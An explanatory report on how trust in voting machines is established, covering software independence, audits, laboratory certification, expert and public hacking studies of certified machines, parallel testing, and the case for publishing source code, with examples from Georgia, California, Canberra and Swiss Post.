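# Verifying voting machines and election systems: how public trust in high-stakes measuring devices is established

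## Why is a voting machine hard to check?

A voting machine records or counts votes. It is an unusual measuring instrument because it measures the choice of an electorate, and its reading settles who governs. The losing side must accept that reading too, though it has strong reason to doubt it. A similar difficulty arises with any device whose reading settles something people fight over, from a police breath tester to a truth detector (any existing or proposed device meant to show whether a person believes what he or she says). Elections offer a long public record of attempts to deal with this difficulty.

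In the United States, state and local governments buy voting equipment from private vendors, while the federal government writes standards and tests machines. The modern equipment dates back to the Help America Vote Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the disputed 2000 presidential election. The act funded new machines and required every polling place to offer voters with disabilities a way to vote privately and without help.

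### Following one vote

A voter's choice of a candidate named Adams can reach the reported total by several routes, according to *Voting Equipment*, a guide from Verified Voting, which keeps a national database of election machines.

On hand-marked paper, she fills in an oval beside Adams's name and feeds the sheet into an optical scanner, a machine that reads and counts marked paper ballots. (Some places collect the sheets and scan them at a central office.) The scanner adds one to Adams's total and the sheet goes into a box. After the polls close, poll workers retrieve the scanner's totals and the election office adds them to those from other precincts. The scanner can get her vote wrong. In *Evidence-Based Elections and Software Independence*, the MIT computer scientist Ronald Rivest (2025) lists causes such as stray marks from folds, programming errors, hacking, and differences between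 how the machine and a person read a mark. But the sheet she marked herself is still available after the scan.

On a direct-recording machine, a voter touches Adams's name on a screen and the machine stores the vote in its own memory. Poll workers later take out a cartridge or card, and the election office adds its votes to the total. The basic version keeps no paper record. If faulty software stored a vote for Baker while the screen showed Adams, the voter would not notice, and a recount would only read the same memory again.

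Some direct-recording machines have an attached printer that prints the voter's choices for her to read before she confirms the vote. The printout is the paper trail, which officials also call a voter-verified paper audit trail (VVPAT). The reported total usually comes from the electronic memory. The paper can be used in an audit or recount if state law provides for it.

A ballot-marking device looks much the same to the voter. She touches Adams's name, but the machine keeps no lasting record of the vote. It prints a completed paper ballot, which a scanner counts. Vendors developed these devices for voters with disabilities, and starting in 2014 some places gave them to all in-person voters. Many print the choices twice, as text and as a barcode or QR code. If the scanner counts the code, the voter cannot read the part of her ballot that is counted. Georgia's scanners count the code. In 2024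 its legislature banned the codes from the official count as of July 2026, but it found no replacement and in June 2026 delayed the change until 2028, according to ABC News' *Georgia's QR codes for counting votes will remain for midterms* (2026).

Most American voters now use paper ballots. Bipartisan Policy Center's *United in Security* (2026) reports that 69 percent of voters in 2026 use hand-marked ballots and 27 percent use ballot-marking devices. It lists the remaining 4 percent as using paperless direct-recording machines, which looks too high. Sherman (2026), in *Trump’s promise to require only paper ballots stalls*, reported that only Louisiana still has machines without a paper trail. *What Is Meant by the Term ‘Paper Ballots’*, a Declare News primer that uses Verified Voting's data, puts the paperless share of registered voters at 22 percent in 2016, 9 percent in 2020 and 1.3 percent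 in 2024. Most of the 4 percent probably vote on direct-recording machines with a paper trail, which Ballotpedia's *Voting machines* still lists for parts of several states, including West Virginia and Wisconsin.

The breakdown by machine is quite different from the breakdown by voter. Ballot-marking devices made up 61.6 percent of the 365,076 units in use in 2024 and scanners only 28.3 percent, according to the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Errata Note 2024 EAVS v2* (2026). This is likely because one scanner can serve a whole polling place, while a ballot-marking device serves one voter at a time.

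Louisiana, the holdout still using paperless voting machines, was evaluating replacements in December 2026. Two earlier attempts to replace them had failed, and some of the machines are about 35 years old, according to WBRZ's *Louisiana moves closer to choosing new voting machines* (2026).

### Why there is no account to check

A voting machine is harder to check than a bank's computer mostly because ballots are secret. If a bank's computer takes money from the wrong account, the customer sees it on a statement and complains, and the bank traces the transaction by name. The error is found because the customer and the bank both have records of the transaction, and at least one of them wants those records to agree.

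In an election, no one may hold a record that connects a voter to a vote. Rivest writes that each vote must stay secret even if the voter wishes otherwise, and that no voter may leave with a receipt showing how he or she voted. A voter who could prove her choice could sell her vote, or an employer could demand to see the proof. Officials can usefully compare the number of people who signed in with the number of votes in the machine, but they cannot check whether each person's vote was recorded correctly.

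In one incident, a direct-recording system that officials expected to store 10,000 votes could store only 3,000. As a result, 4,400 votes were lost and part of the election had to be rerun. A bank that lost data this way could rebuild much of its ledger from its customers' records, but voters have no records of their votes to offer.

Secrecy also makes complaints hard to settle. In October 2026 Stella Parton, Dolly Parton's sister, reported that a touchscreen in Nashville had recorded her choice wrongly three times. *Dolly Parton's sister claimed a voting machine switched her vote* (Nissenbaum, 2026) reported that Tennessee officials found no evidence of machines switching votes and concluded that she had most likely kept touching the wrong part of the screen. That conclusion is reasonable, but such an inquiry can hardly establish more than a likelihood. Only the voter knows what she meant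 to choose, and election records generally do not capture her interaction with the screen, so a complaint caused by a faulty machine looks the same to officials as one caused by a slipped finger.

### Why no one can vouch for the machine

For most instruments, people can appoint an expert whom everybody trusts to check them, but elections have no such person. Rivest treats all parties as suspect, including vendors, voters, election officials, candidates and foreign states.

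The Trump administration focused attention on outsiders before the 2026 midterms, when it warned about foreign-made parts in voting machines. Experts rated the danger of serious meddling as low, according to Votebeat's *Do Chinese-made parts pose a threat to U.S. voting machines?* (2026). Vendors are a different concern because they write the software, and one mistake can reach every county that buys it. Voters also make mistakes, and a few might sell their votes if they could prove how they voted.

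Election officials are the hardest case because they keep the machines between elections and know them best. A Colorado jury convicted Tina Peters, a former county clerk, of felonies connected with breaches of election equipment security. The governor commuted her prison sentence in May 2026, which Verified Voting's *Voting Equipment News* reported along with a protest from the organization's president. Officials also make honest mistakes. Gomen, Karusala and colleagues (2026), in *Bless his heart... he thought all we did was push a button*, gathered interviews and survey answers from 50 officials in 20 states and found that poor design contributed substantially to mistakes with election technology. They also note that formal analyses of election security often rely on officials to notice an attack, though officials are among those who might misuse the machines.

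Whatever evidence an election produces therefore has to persuade someone who would take none of these people's word for it.

### Software independence

Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems*, argued that testing cannot remove all doubt about a voting machine. Two transposed characters in a large program can cause a fault, and finding every such error is either impossible or prohibitively expensive. Checking that the machine is running the certified software does not show that the certified software is correct. Rehearsals before an election can also miss faults, because some machines ran the rehearsal on different software from the software they used for real votes. Rivest (2008), in *On the notion of ‘software independence’ in voting systems*, argued that the software may well be correct, but that convincing other people of this is effectively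 impossible. He advised verifying the election results rather than the voting system.

This difficulty motivates the property that Rivest and Wack named software independence. A system has this property if "an undetected change or error in its software" cannot cause "an undetectable change ..." The software may still be bad, and may even pick the wrong winner, but there must be some sign that something went wrong.

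Rivest's test of a voting system is to imagine an adversary who can secretly replace any of its software. A system with hand-marked ballots and an optical scanner passes because a hand count of the ballots would expose any false result the adversary made the scanner report. Many cryptographic systems also pass, including those with end-to-end verifiability, which lets voters check that their votes were included and lets anyone check the tally without revealing individual votes. A paperless direct-recording machine fails because the adversary can change the only record of the votes.

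A system is strongly software-independent if officials can detect a wrong outcome and correct it without rerunning the election, and weakly so if they can only detect the error. For a direct-recording machine with a paper trail, the difference can depend on the law alone. The independence is strong if the printout can legally serve as the official ballot, because officials can then count the paper, and weak if the printout can only reveal an error. Version 2.0 of the federal voting system guidelines, from February 2021, includes the basic principle and extends it to hardware.

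Experts disagree about whether ballot-marking devices meet the definition. Rivest and Wack counted them as strongly software-independent because the voter can read the printed ballot before a scanner counts it. Rivest later made explicit the assumption that enough voters check it. In *A Declaration of Software Independence*, Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues (2023) group the devices with paperless machines as systems that demand blind confidence, and they cite considerable evidence that voters rarely check a printout. So for about a quarter of American voters, whether the system qualifies depends on whether enough voters check their printouts. For a blind voter, who may need software to read the printout back, the system can fail to qualify even if everyone else checks theirs.

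### What the formal definitions exposed

When Jamroga and colleagues tried to express the definition of software independence mathematically, they found that it allowed systems nobody would want. It doesn't penalize false alarms, so a system that rejects every result, right or wrong, meets it. It also doesn't specify who must be able to detect errors. They describe a toy election in which one trusted official privately counts the paper ballots, compares the count with the scanner's total, and announces the winner. The system is software-independent because the official would catch a wrong total caused by faulty software, but the public has to take the official's word for the result.

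Detection also depends on which checks are legal and affordable. A system might pass a test of whether problems can be detected only if investigators are allowed to use an expensive forensic method. A system that fails today could pass after someone invents a better method, much as DNA analysis changed what counted as evidence in criminal cases.

Then there is the matter of probability. Suppose officials publish scans of all the ballots and then compare one paper ballot, drawn at random, with its scan. If someone altered 2 percent of the scans, this check has a 2 percent chance of noticing. Detection is possible, so the original wording is satisfied, but few losing candidates would be. To deal with this, Jamroga and colleagues treat the election as a contest between an attacker and a checker. The attacker knows the checker's plan but not which ballots the random draw will pick. Two numbers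 then describe the plan:

- ε is the largest chance, over all feasible attacks, that the checker rejects a correct outcome.
- δ is the largest chance, over all feasible attacks, that the checker accepts a wrong one.

A checker who ignored the evidence and rejected results at random with probability p would have ε = p and δ = 1 − p, which always sum to 1. A real system must at least keep ε + δ below 1. A full and accurate hand count of well-kept paper ballots achieves ε = 0 and δ = 0. A risk-limiting audit checks randomly drawn ballots by hand and has a known minimum chance of correcting a wrong outcome. Its ε is 0, and its δ equals a limit that officials set in advance, such as 5 percent.

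These numbers still depend on the assumptions that officials kept the paper safe and that only eligible people voted. Rivest gives the example of an electronic poll book, the device that checks voters in, with no paper record of each arrival. The count of voters then depends on the poll book's software being correct, however good the ballots are.

### From a checkable system to a checked election

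Software independence does not require anyone to check the results. Rivest notes that a scanner system would still have the property in a state that skipped audits whenever the margin exceeded 10 percent, though he thinks skipping them is a bad idea. Philip Stark and David Wagner responded to this problem in 2012 by proposing evidence-based elections, which produce convincing public evidence that the reported winner really won. Under their proposal, officials who cannot produce that evidence should admit it.

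Rivest and Virza, in *Software Independence Revisited*, quote the formula "evidence = auditability + auditing." A strongly software-independent system provides auditability by leaving an audit trail. Auditing takes two steps. A compliance audit checks whether the trail is intact by examining the chain of custody, the record of who held the ballots and how they were sealed. A risk-limiting audit then checks whether the trail supports the announced winner. The compliance audit comes first because even a perfect sample of swapped ballots can confirm the wrong winner.

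Rivest told an audience in 2025 that, under this approach, a foreign country or even one of the candidates could supply the voting software, as long as officials conduct audits. He treats the ballots that voters have verified as the ground truth, meaning the correct answer known independently of the device, and the software as only a quick way to guess at it.

Whether people trust a voting machine is a separate question from whether it deserves trust. Verified Voting's stated aim, "justified public confidence," requires that machines be trustworthy and that people trust them. Rivest and Wack observed that people readily shop on websites because the address begins with "https," with little idea of what the "s" stands for. They took this as a hopeful sign that voters could grow comfortable with cryptography. It is also a warning, since most shoppers would feel just as reassured if the encryption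 were broken.

Distrust can be just as poorly grounded in fact. In Antrim County, Michigan, human errors and software with too few safeguards against them produced a wrong count in 2020. Gomen and colleagues recount that an election security expert traced the causes in a 2022 report, but by then the miscount had become a central story in the movement that claimed the presidential election was stolen. Praise can be mistaken too. Declare News reported that President Trump praised Dallas County, Texas, for adopting all-paper ballots, although the county was already using them.

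## What do certification and expert inspection show?

In the United States, a laboratory, a state and a county may each test a voting machine before it counts a real vote. These tests catch many ordinary faults. But several groups of outside experts have examined machines that passed them and found ways to change votes without voters or officials noticing.

### Laboratory certification

The U.S. Election Assistance Commission (EAC) publishes the federal standards, called the Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG). Compliance is voluntary unless state law requires it, according to the EAC's *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG) Migration* (2025).

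A manufacturer that wants certification chooses an accredited laboratory and pays for the testing. VotingWorks, a nonprofit maker of voting equipment, chose SLI Compliance in Colorado (EAC, *Approval of VotingWorks VotingWorks VxSuite 4.0 Testing Application Package*, 2025). The EAC then reviews the laboratory's plan, test cases and report to decide whether the testing was sufficient (EAC, *Approval of VotingWorks VxSuite 4.0 Test Report*, 2026).

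*VotingWorks VxSuite 4.0 Voting System Test Report* (Bickley, 2026) describes SLI's 18 months of work on the VotingWorks system, which ended in June 2026. Reviewers read the source code and the manuals. Testers ran mock elections from start to finish, pushed the system to its maximum volume, and ran 87 test cases on access control alone. A subcontractor exposed the equipment to heat, cold, vibration and simulated lightning surges. The laboratory reported the faults it found and tested again after they were fixed. It then recommended certification, which VotingWorks (2026) announced on September 28.

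A machine that passes these tests is less likely to break down in a hot gymnasium or lose votes on a busy day. The evidence about security is weaker. Bickley warns that the results apply only to the items tested. The laboratory's test suites and detailed source code findings are proprietary, even though VotingWorks publishes its code. The system also relies on Linux and dozens of other off-the-shelf packages. SLI checked these packages for modifications and reviewed code only where it found them.

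An unmodified package can still have flaws. Appel and Stark (2020), in *Evidence-Based Elections*, cite estimates of 0.1 to 1 defects per thousand lines of good commercial software, and say Linux has 27 million lines. At those rates, Linux would contain 2,700 to 27,000 defects. A voting machine runs only part of that code, and only a few defects would let an attacker take control of the machine, but one such defect may be enough.

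The current standard, VVSG 2.0, also includes penetration testing, in which specialists attack the system to find weaknesses. Free Speech For People, an advocacy group, objects that the results are secret and that manufacturers don't have to fix the weaknesses found, as long as the system meets the written requirements. If so, voters can't learn from a certificate how the system performed in this testing.

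In October 2026, EAC's *Certified Voting Systems* listed only four systems that had passed VVSG 2.0: two versions of Hart InterCivic's Verity Vanguard, one system from Smartmatic, and the one from VotingWorks. The full list from January, EAC's *Certified Voting Systems* (2026), had 88 entries, many of them successive versions of the same product, and 81 of those met only the 2005 guidelines. Manufacturers have had to use VVSG 2.0 for new systems since November 2023, but EAC (2023) let them keep making limited changes to older systems, which counties can still use.

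Most voters still depend on the older standard. ES&S, a major vendor, had two systems under VVSG 2.0 review in October 2026, but all its systems in use were certified to VVSG 1.0, according to its *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Hart InterCivic's *Virginia and Hart Celebrate a New VVSG 2.0 Chapter with Verity Vanguard* named only six Virginia jurisdictions that would first use the company's new system that November.

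### Checks after delivery

A laboratory tests a few sample units, so a buyer has to find out whether the delivered machines match them. In an acceptance test, staff inspect each new unit, confirm its version and run some votes through it. For many years Georgia paid a center at Kennesaw State University to check every machine before it went to a county, but nobody was checking the center itself. The state ended the contract in October 2017, after an investigation revealed that the center had known of critical weaknesses before the 2016 election and had not properly reported them.

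Before each election, officials also run a logic and accuracy test. They mark a deck of ballots whose totals they know, scan it, and compare the machine's totals with their own. If the deck has 12 votes for Adams and 7 for Baker, but the scanner reports 7 for Adams and 12 for Baker, someone has probably programmed the candidates in the wrong positions. A good deck gives every candidate a different total, because equal totals would hide this mistake. The test is a good way to catch errors in setting up a particular election, which no laboratory could have caught years earlier.

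Officials can also compare the software installed on a machine with the certified copy. Georgia did this after the 2020 election. Pro V&V, a voting system test laboratory, extracted the software from a random sample of touchscreens and scanners in six counties and checked that only the certified version was present. It found no evidence of tampering, as the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2020) reported.

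Extracting the software matters because a tampered machine can misreport its own contents to match what the checkers expect. Even a careful comparison with the certified copy covers only the sampled machines at the time of the check. As Rivest and Wack pointed out, a match also does not show that the certified copy is correct.

### What experts found in certified machines

In 2003, the source code for a Diebold touchscreen voting machine appeared on a public website. Tadayoshi Kohno, Adam Stubblefield, Aviel Rubin and Dan Wallach analyzed it without access to a machine. They concluded that ordinary voters could cast extra votes and that insiders could do far more. Diebold answered that the code was out of date and that the researchers had ignored election procedures. Maryland, which was buying the machines, commissioned its own review, which found that the system, as deployed, was at high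 risk of compromise. The state went ahead with the purchase and promised improvements.

Three years later Ariel Feldman, Alex Halderman and Edward Felten at Princeton obtained an actual Diebold machine from a private source. They showed that a person with brief access to it could install software that altered votes and changed the machine's own records to match. The software could also spread through the memory cards that officials moved between machines. Diebold again replied that the version was old and that real elections had protections the laboratory lacked.

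Experts with official access reached similar conclusions. In 2007 California's secretary of state, Debra Bowen, gave University of California teams the machines, source code and manuals of three vendors, Diebold, Hart and Sequoia. The teams defeated the security of all three systems within weeks. Matt Bishop, who led the attack teams, called the findings a lower bound because his teams had run out of time. Bowen withdrew approval of the machines and restored it under new conditions. She limited most polling places to a single Diebold or Sequoia touchscreen, mainly for voters with disabilities, and ordered counties to count those machines' paper trails by hand.

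New Jersey's response was much milder. In the February 2008 presidential primary, a software bug caused 37 paperless machines to record more Republican votes than voters had signed in to cast. The machines had federal approval only under standards from 1990. In a lawsuit over their use, a judge gave the Princeton computer scientist Andrew Appel access to machines and source code. Appel showed in open court that an intruder could replace a machine's vote-counting program in under seven minutes. The state added tamper-evident seals, but Appel showed that these could also be defeated. In 2010 the judge let New Jersey keep the machines but ordered tighter security.

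The newest of these studies covers the ImageCast X, a ballot-marking device. Georgia's in-person voters have used it since 2020, including in 2026, according to Billard and Emerson of Verified Voting. Halderman, by then at the University of Michigan, and Drew Springall of Auburn University examined one for about twelve weeks under a court order, without the source code. They found flaws that could let an attacker change the votes on printed ballots, including the codes that scanners count. One flaw could let malicious software spread from a county's central computer to the county's voting machines.

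The judge kept their 2021 report sealed until June 2023. Meanwhile, the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, confirmed the flaws, recommended defenses and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited them in an election. The vendor, Dominion (now Liberty Vote), updated its software, and the EAC certified the new version in March 2023. Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, decided not to install it until after the 2024 election, calling the risks theoretical and the statewide update a large job.

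Over two decades, experts with different kinds of access found serious flaws in machines that had passed official tests. Gomen and colleagues credit this work as part of the reason most states had given up direct-recording machines by 2024. The studies show that earlier certificates gave little protection against a skilled attacker. All of these machines predate VVSG 2.0, so the findings do not establish that the newest systems have comparable flaws.

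### Why passing a test cannot prove honesty

Software that behaves correctly only during testing is a harder problem than a flaw that testers might overlook.

Volkswagen sold about 11 million cars worldwide with such software. Its diesel engines met American emissions limits in the laboratory because the software detected official test conditions and turned the pollution controls fully on. In ordinary driving, some models emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers working with West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road, and the company admitted the deception in 2015.

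The laboratory had measured emissions accurately, but the software kept those measurements from reflecting emissions on the road, which regulators wanted to know about. A dishonest voting machine could similarly recognize a test and count correctly only then. It has a clock, and a few dozen test ballots run through in a county warehouse look little like a day of voting. More testing of the same kind wouldn't help, since the machine would pass every time.

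One remedy, called parallel testing, is to make the test as much like an election as possible. On election day, officials pick machines at random, take them out of service before voters use them, and enter known votes, ideally at a normal pace until the polls close. This makes it harder for the software to detect that the votes are not real, and an attacker cannot know in advance which machines will be tested.

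Georgia ran a test like this on November 3, 2026, amid a dispute over its voting machines. That summer the Justice Department had planned to send 260 FBI analysts to Atlanta to help investigate the 2020 election, according to WABE's *Fight over Georgia voting system escalates ahead of November elections* (2026). Raffensperger said no law required the test and he wanted to give voters more confidence.

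WSB-TV's *Georgia Election 2026* (2026) reported that investigators collected machines from three randomly chosen counties that morning. The state's specialists had entered a set of votes on their own equipment the week before. They entered the same votes on the counties' machines and checked that the ballots and totals matched. This test compared outputs, whereas the 2020 audit had compared the software itself. Matching outputs are good evidence that the county machines worked like the state's equipment on those votes. The comparison would not reveal a flaw that both shared, or one that stayed inactive during the test.

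Sample size also matters. If a fraction *f* of a large number of machines is bad and officials draw *n* at random, the chance of drawing at least one bad machine is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With 5 percent of machines bad, a sample of 20 includes a bad one about 64 percent of the time, and a sample of 60 about 95 percent of the time. Georgia has 159 counties. If someone had tampered with every machine in ten of them, a random draw of three counties would have included at least one of those ten only about 18 percent of the time.

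A test may reveal at noon that a machine is switching votes, but other machines may have been doing the same since the polls opened. Officials cannot tell from the test how many votes the machines changed or who should have won. On a paperless system, they may be unable to recover those votes.

### Do real procedures keep attackers out?

Vendors and officials have responded to nearly all of these studies in much the same way. They say the researchers had hours or weeks alone with a machine, while a real attacker would face locks, seals, cameras and poll workers. This objection has some merit. A voter who started dismantling a touchscreen at a polling place would attract attention, and it would be even harder to tamper with enough machines to change a statewide result.

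This argument is weaker if an attacker can avoid visiting each machine. Appel and Stark point out that even machines that never connect to the internet need new files listing the contests and candidates for every election. Officials usually load these files from memory cards or USB drives, which can also carry malicious software. So an attacker might only need to reach the computer that prepares the files. The Princeton group demonstrated this kind of spread on the Diebold machine, and Halderman and Springall reported a similar risk in Georgia.

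Procedures offer the least protection against the people who carry them out, as the Tina Peters case in Colorado showed. In another case, in January 2021, local officials in Coffee County, Georgia, let allies of President Trump into the election office, where a hired team copied the state's voting software.

In the dispute over Halderman's report, Dominion hired MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, to assess the attacks that Halderman and Springall described. MITRE's 2022 assessment judged the attacks impractical, but it assumed that officials strictly controlled access to the equipment. The Coffee County breach, which happened before the assessment, shows that officials in at least one Georgia county had not done so.

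None of this shows that anyone has used such an attack to change the winner of an American election. In November 2020, 59 computer scientists signed a letter saying they knew of no credible evidence that technical tampering had altered the presidential result in any state. The letter offers only limited reassurance, because none of the signers had examined the machines after the vote. The officials' reply reduces the estimated likelihood of an attack, but it relies on the public trusting the people who guard the machines.

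### Public hacking events

Since 2017 the DEF CON security conference in Las Vegas has invited attendees to attack voting equipment at its Voting Village. Participants, many of whom had never handled a voting machine, found weaknesses within days or even hours. Participants at later events found new flaws in models that experts had already studied, and old flaws that vendors knew about but had not fixed. Some machines had arrived with security features switched off.

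The National Association of Secretaries of State made the fair objection in 2018 that the event did not reproduce the networks or physical security of a real election. Many of the machines were second-hand, and participants could take them apart freely. A successful attack in a conference room is weak evidence of how likely the same attack is in a polling place.

The events did weaken the idea that only a handful of professors could find such flaws, and they put public pressure on officials. In September 2017, weeks after the first Voting Village, Virginia withdrew approval of its remaining paperless touchscreens, two months before an election for governor. In 2023 the vendors ES&S, Hart and Unisyn took part in a more controlled version organized by an industry group. They supplied current equipment to researchers and agreed to work on the flaws found. By then, Brazil's electoral authority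 had been running official public tests of its own machines for more than a decade.

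## Does publishing the source code make a machine trustworthy?

Software begins as source code, the instructions that programmers write and other programmers can read. For most American voting machines, only the vendor, a test laboratory and a few officials or hired reviewers see it. Some reformers want vendors to publish it, and many of them also want it to be open source, meaning that anyone may reuse and modify it.

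Publishing the source code lets experts look for flaws without waiting for a leak or a lawsuit, but a voter cannot tell from the code which program is running in the scanner in front of her.

### The argument for open code

The most familiar argument for publishing source code is that more readers will find more mistakes. In *A Transparent, Open-Source Vision for U.S. Elections*, Mestel also reports the arguments that programmers take more care when strangers can read their work, and that hiding the code fails anyway because attackers can steal it or reconstruct enough of it from the finished program.

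In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Designers of modern encryption follow the same rule, as Increment's *Voting for transparency* (2019) explains. They publish the method, invite people to attack it, and keep only the keys secret.

Voting machine vendors have not kept their secrets well, as the Diebold leak and the breaches in Colorado and Georgia showed. An attacker may not need the source code anyway. Schneier's *Entries Tagged “voting”* quotes an analyst who used a known scanner flaw, public records and an AI coding agent to study how people voted in Georgia's May 2026 primary, without looking at source code. The flaw affects scanners in 21 states and can reveal the order in which voters cast their ballots, which threatens ballot secrecy.

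Another argument is that election software should be publicly owned. Three companies, Dominion, ES&S and Hart InterCivic, had roughly 90 percent of the American market when Mestel wrote. Ben Adida, a cryptographer who co-founded the nonprofit VotingWorks, told Increment that counting votes "should not be a privatized operation." Free & Fair, which promotes open-source election systems, argues that a county should own the code it pays for, so that it can hire another company to change it. It also wants citizens to be free to inspect the code and say publicly what they find. These are separate demands, since a county can own its code and still keep it secret.

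### The vendors' objection

In August 2023, an ES&S representative told New Hampshire officials that open code could be dangerous. He said that if the FBI were constructing a building, "they're not going to put the blueprints out online." The large vendors point out that they already show their code to federal test laboratories and other outside reviewers, but they don't post it publicly because they worry about exposing weaknesses, according to Votebeat's *Can VotingWorks’ publicly viewable software code help restore faith in voting machines?* (2025).

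The comparison has some force because voting machines are slow to repair. Anyone may suggest a fix to VotingWorks, but the company must submit it to the EAC before customers can install it. The EAC accepted VotingWorks's application for its next version on October 16, 2026, and *Voting Systems Under Test* (EAC, 2026) still listed the test plan as under review the following month. A flaw could therefore be public for months before the machines were fixed.

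But keeping plans from the public does not keep them from a foreign intelligence service. *Election integrity requires free software* (Kooyman, 2026) quotes Adida's reply that determined attackers will work out the design anyway, so secrecy mainly shuts out people who would help improve it. Voters also have a claim to know how a machine counts their votes, whereas they have no such claim to see the floor plan of an FBI office. Secrecy probably does delay less capable attackers, but that benefit seems small compared with the loss of outside review.

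Pamela Smith, the president of Verified Voting, told Mestel that reviewers of open code might still miss errors because there is so much to read and so little time. VotingWorks has hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and Adida doesn't expect anyone to read them all. He expects a curious person to look up one matter, such as how the scanner handles a crooked sheet, which means reading only a few hundred lines. By early 2024 a small number of outside programmers had suggested improvements, and VotingWorks had accepted some of them. In a post on its news page, VotingWorks describes all software, including its own, as vulnerable.

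### From published code to a counted vote

Suppose a voter marks her ballot for Adams and feeds it into a scanner whose code is public. Experts have read the code and agree that it adds one to Adams's total. Their opinion helps her only if the scanner is running the published code.

Before a computer can run source code, a program called a compiler must translate it into machine instructions, which are very hard for people to read. A dishonest vendor could publish one version of the code and compile another.

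A reproducible build lets anyone confirm that a program was compiled from the published source code. Ordinarily, two people who compile the same code get slightly different files, because the compiler may record details such as the time or folder names. Programmers can remove these differences and publish the exact tools and settings they used. Anyone can then compile the code the same way and check whether the result matches the official program, usually by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if even one bit of a file changes.

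Federal certification relies on witnesses. Before VotingWorks could receive its certificate, its management and the laboratory had to sign a letter to the EAC stating, under penalty of law, that they had performed a "trusted build," a controlled compilation of the software. The company also had to deposit the software in an approved repository and give election officials tools to identify it. A skeptic still has to trust the people who were present, whereas a reproducible build would let the skeptic repeat the compilation.

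Even a perfect match doesn't show that the compiler can be trusted. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained why in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He described a compiler that detects when it is translating the program that checks passwords and adds a secret way in. Nobody could find this trick by reading the password program's source code, but it would be visible in the compiler's. Thompson therefore made the compiler also detect when it is translating its own source code and insert both tricks into the new version. He could then delete them from the source code, and the rigged compiler would still put them into every new version of itself and the secret way in into every password program.

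The same trick could work on a program that counts votes. Everyone who used the rigged compiler would get the same rigged program, so the reproducible build would match, and experts would find no sign of the trick in the program's source code. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code can protect people from programs they have no reason to trust. He added that the trick could be hidden at a lower level, even in the instructions inside a processor.

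David A. Wheeler later developed a partial answer, which he called diverse double-compiling. It requires a second compiler from an independent source:

1. Translate the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. The result is a new compiler that should behave as the source code specifies.
2. Use that new compiler to translate the same source code again.
3. Compare the result with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

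If the process is reproducible, the two files will be identical when the suspect compiler has not been tampered with and will differ when it contains Thompson's trick, unless the second compiler contains the same trick. The method still requires some trust, but an attacker would have to corrupt two unrelated compilers in matching ways, which is much harder than corrupting one.

Next, someone has to load the program onto thousands of machines. Officials can extract each installed copy and compare its hash with the official one, much as Pro V&V did with a sample of Georgia's machines after the 2020 election.

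The last thing to verify is the hardware. Technicians can open the case and compare the parts with a published list. This would expose an unexpected radio transmitter, for example, but not the circuits inside a chip. VotingWorks uses off-the-shelf electronics, which may make sabotage harder because a chip manufacturer is unlikely to know which of its chips will count votes. But VotingWorks did not design those chips and can't publish their full plans.

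A complete check requires reviewing the source code, confirming that the compiler translates it faithfully, reproducing the build, checking the copy installed on each machine, and inspecting the hardware. Few counties could do all of this before every election, and a hand count of paper ballots doesn't require any of it.

### Canberra's published code

The Australian Capital Territory, which includes Canberra, started using electronic voting in some polling places in 2001. Its electoral commission posted the code online, and several readers reported bugs. An academic at the Australian National University found the most serious one. The lead engineer said the bug did not affect the system's function or security, but was glad to hear of it.

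The counting code was harder to get right. Voters in the territory rank candidates, and a winner's surplus votes pass to other candidates at a fraction of their value, so the software has to follow detailed legal rules about transfers and rounding. Researchers at the same university later found further errors in the published code. After the 2020 election, Andrew Conway, Vanessa Teague and colleagues recounted the votes with their own program and found that the official software had made several mistakes, including in rounding, though none changed who won.

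Their recount was possible because the commission also published the anonymous rankings from the ballots. Outsiders could write their own program to count the rankings and compare results, which is often an easier way to find a counting error than reading somebody else's code. But the comparison would not reveal a ranking that a machine had recorded incorrectly, because both programs would count the same wrong ranking.

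### Los Angeles and Travis County

Los Angeles County, which had 5.3 million registered voters in October 2018, decided to develop its own election system because officials could not find one on the market that was big enough. In August 2018 California certified the first part, a system for counting mailed ballots, as the state's first "open-source, publicly owned" election technology, according to i360Gov's *LA County OKs Open Source Election System*.

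Owning its voting system gave Los Angeles County control over its supplier but did little for outside experts. In May 2019 Increment reported that the code was still not public, and it probably remained private well after March 2020, when voters across the county first used the full system with its new ballot-marking devices. A VotingWorks sales sheet from February 2024 described the company's product as the country's only open-source voting system. A rival's advertisement is weak evidence, but the claim would have been easy to disprove if Los Angeles had released its code.

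In Travis County, Texas, which includes Austin, county clerk Dana DeBeauvoir worked with academic experts on a more ambitious design called STAR-Vote. It was open source and combined paper ballots, statistical audits and cryptographic checks. The team published the design in 2013, and the county later asked companies to bid on it. None of the bids covered the whole system. The county gave up in 2017 and bought machines from ES&S the next year.

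Free & Fair blames the shortage of open systems on a vicious cycle in which few counties ask for them, so vendors don't make them. Travis County did ask, but its experience suggests that even a single large county may be too small a market to justify developing a new voting system.

### Swiss Post

Switzerland's experience in 2019 is strong evidence that publishing code can expose serious flaws. Swiss Post, the national postal service, offered an internet voting system from the Spanish company Scytl, and four cantons used it. Swiss Post wanted approval for a new version with stronger cryptographic checks, and federal rules required it to publish the code first.

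Swiss Post published the source code of its voting system in February 2019. Readers had to register and accept conditions on how they reported flaws. Some researchers refused, and an unrestricted copy soon appeared elsewhere. Swiss Post also held a four-week public hacking test with cash rewards. About 3,000 people signed up, and none broke into the voting system.

A few cryptographers who read the code found the serious flaws. In March, Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague reported a mistake in the step that shuffles encrypted votes so that no one can connect them with voters. The system was supposed to produce a mathematical proof that the shuffle had not changed any votes. Because of the mistake, whoever ran that step could have replaced votes and still produced a proof that passed. Thomas Haines and Rolf Haenni found the same flaw independently.

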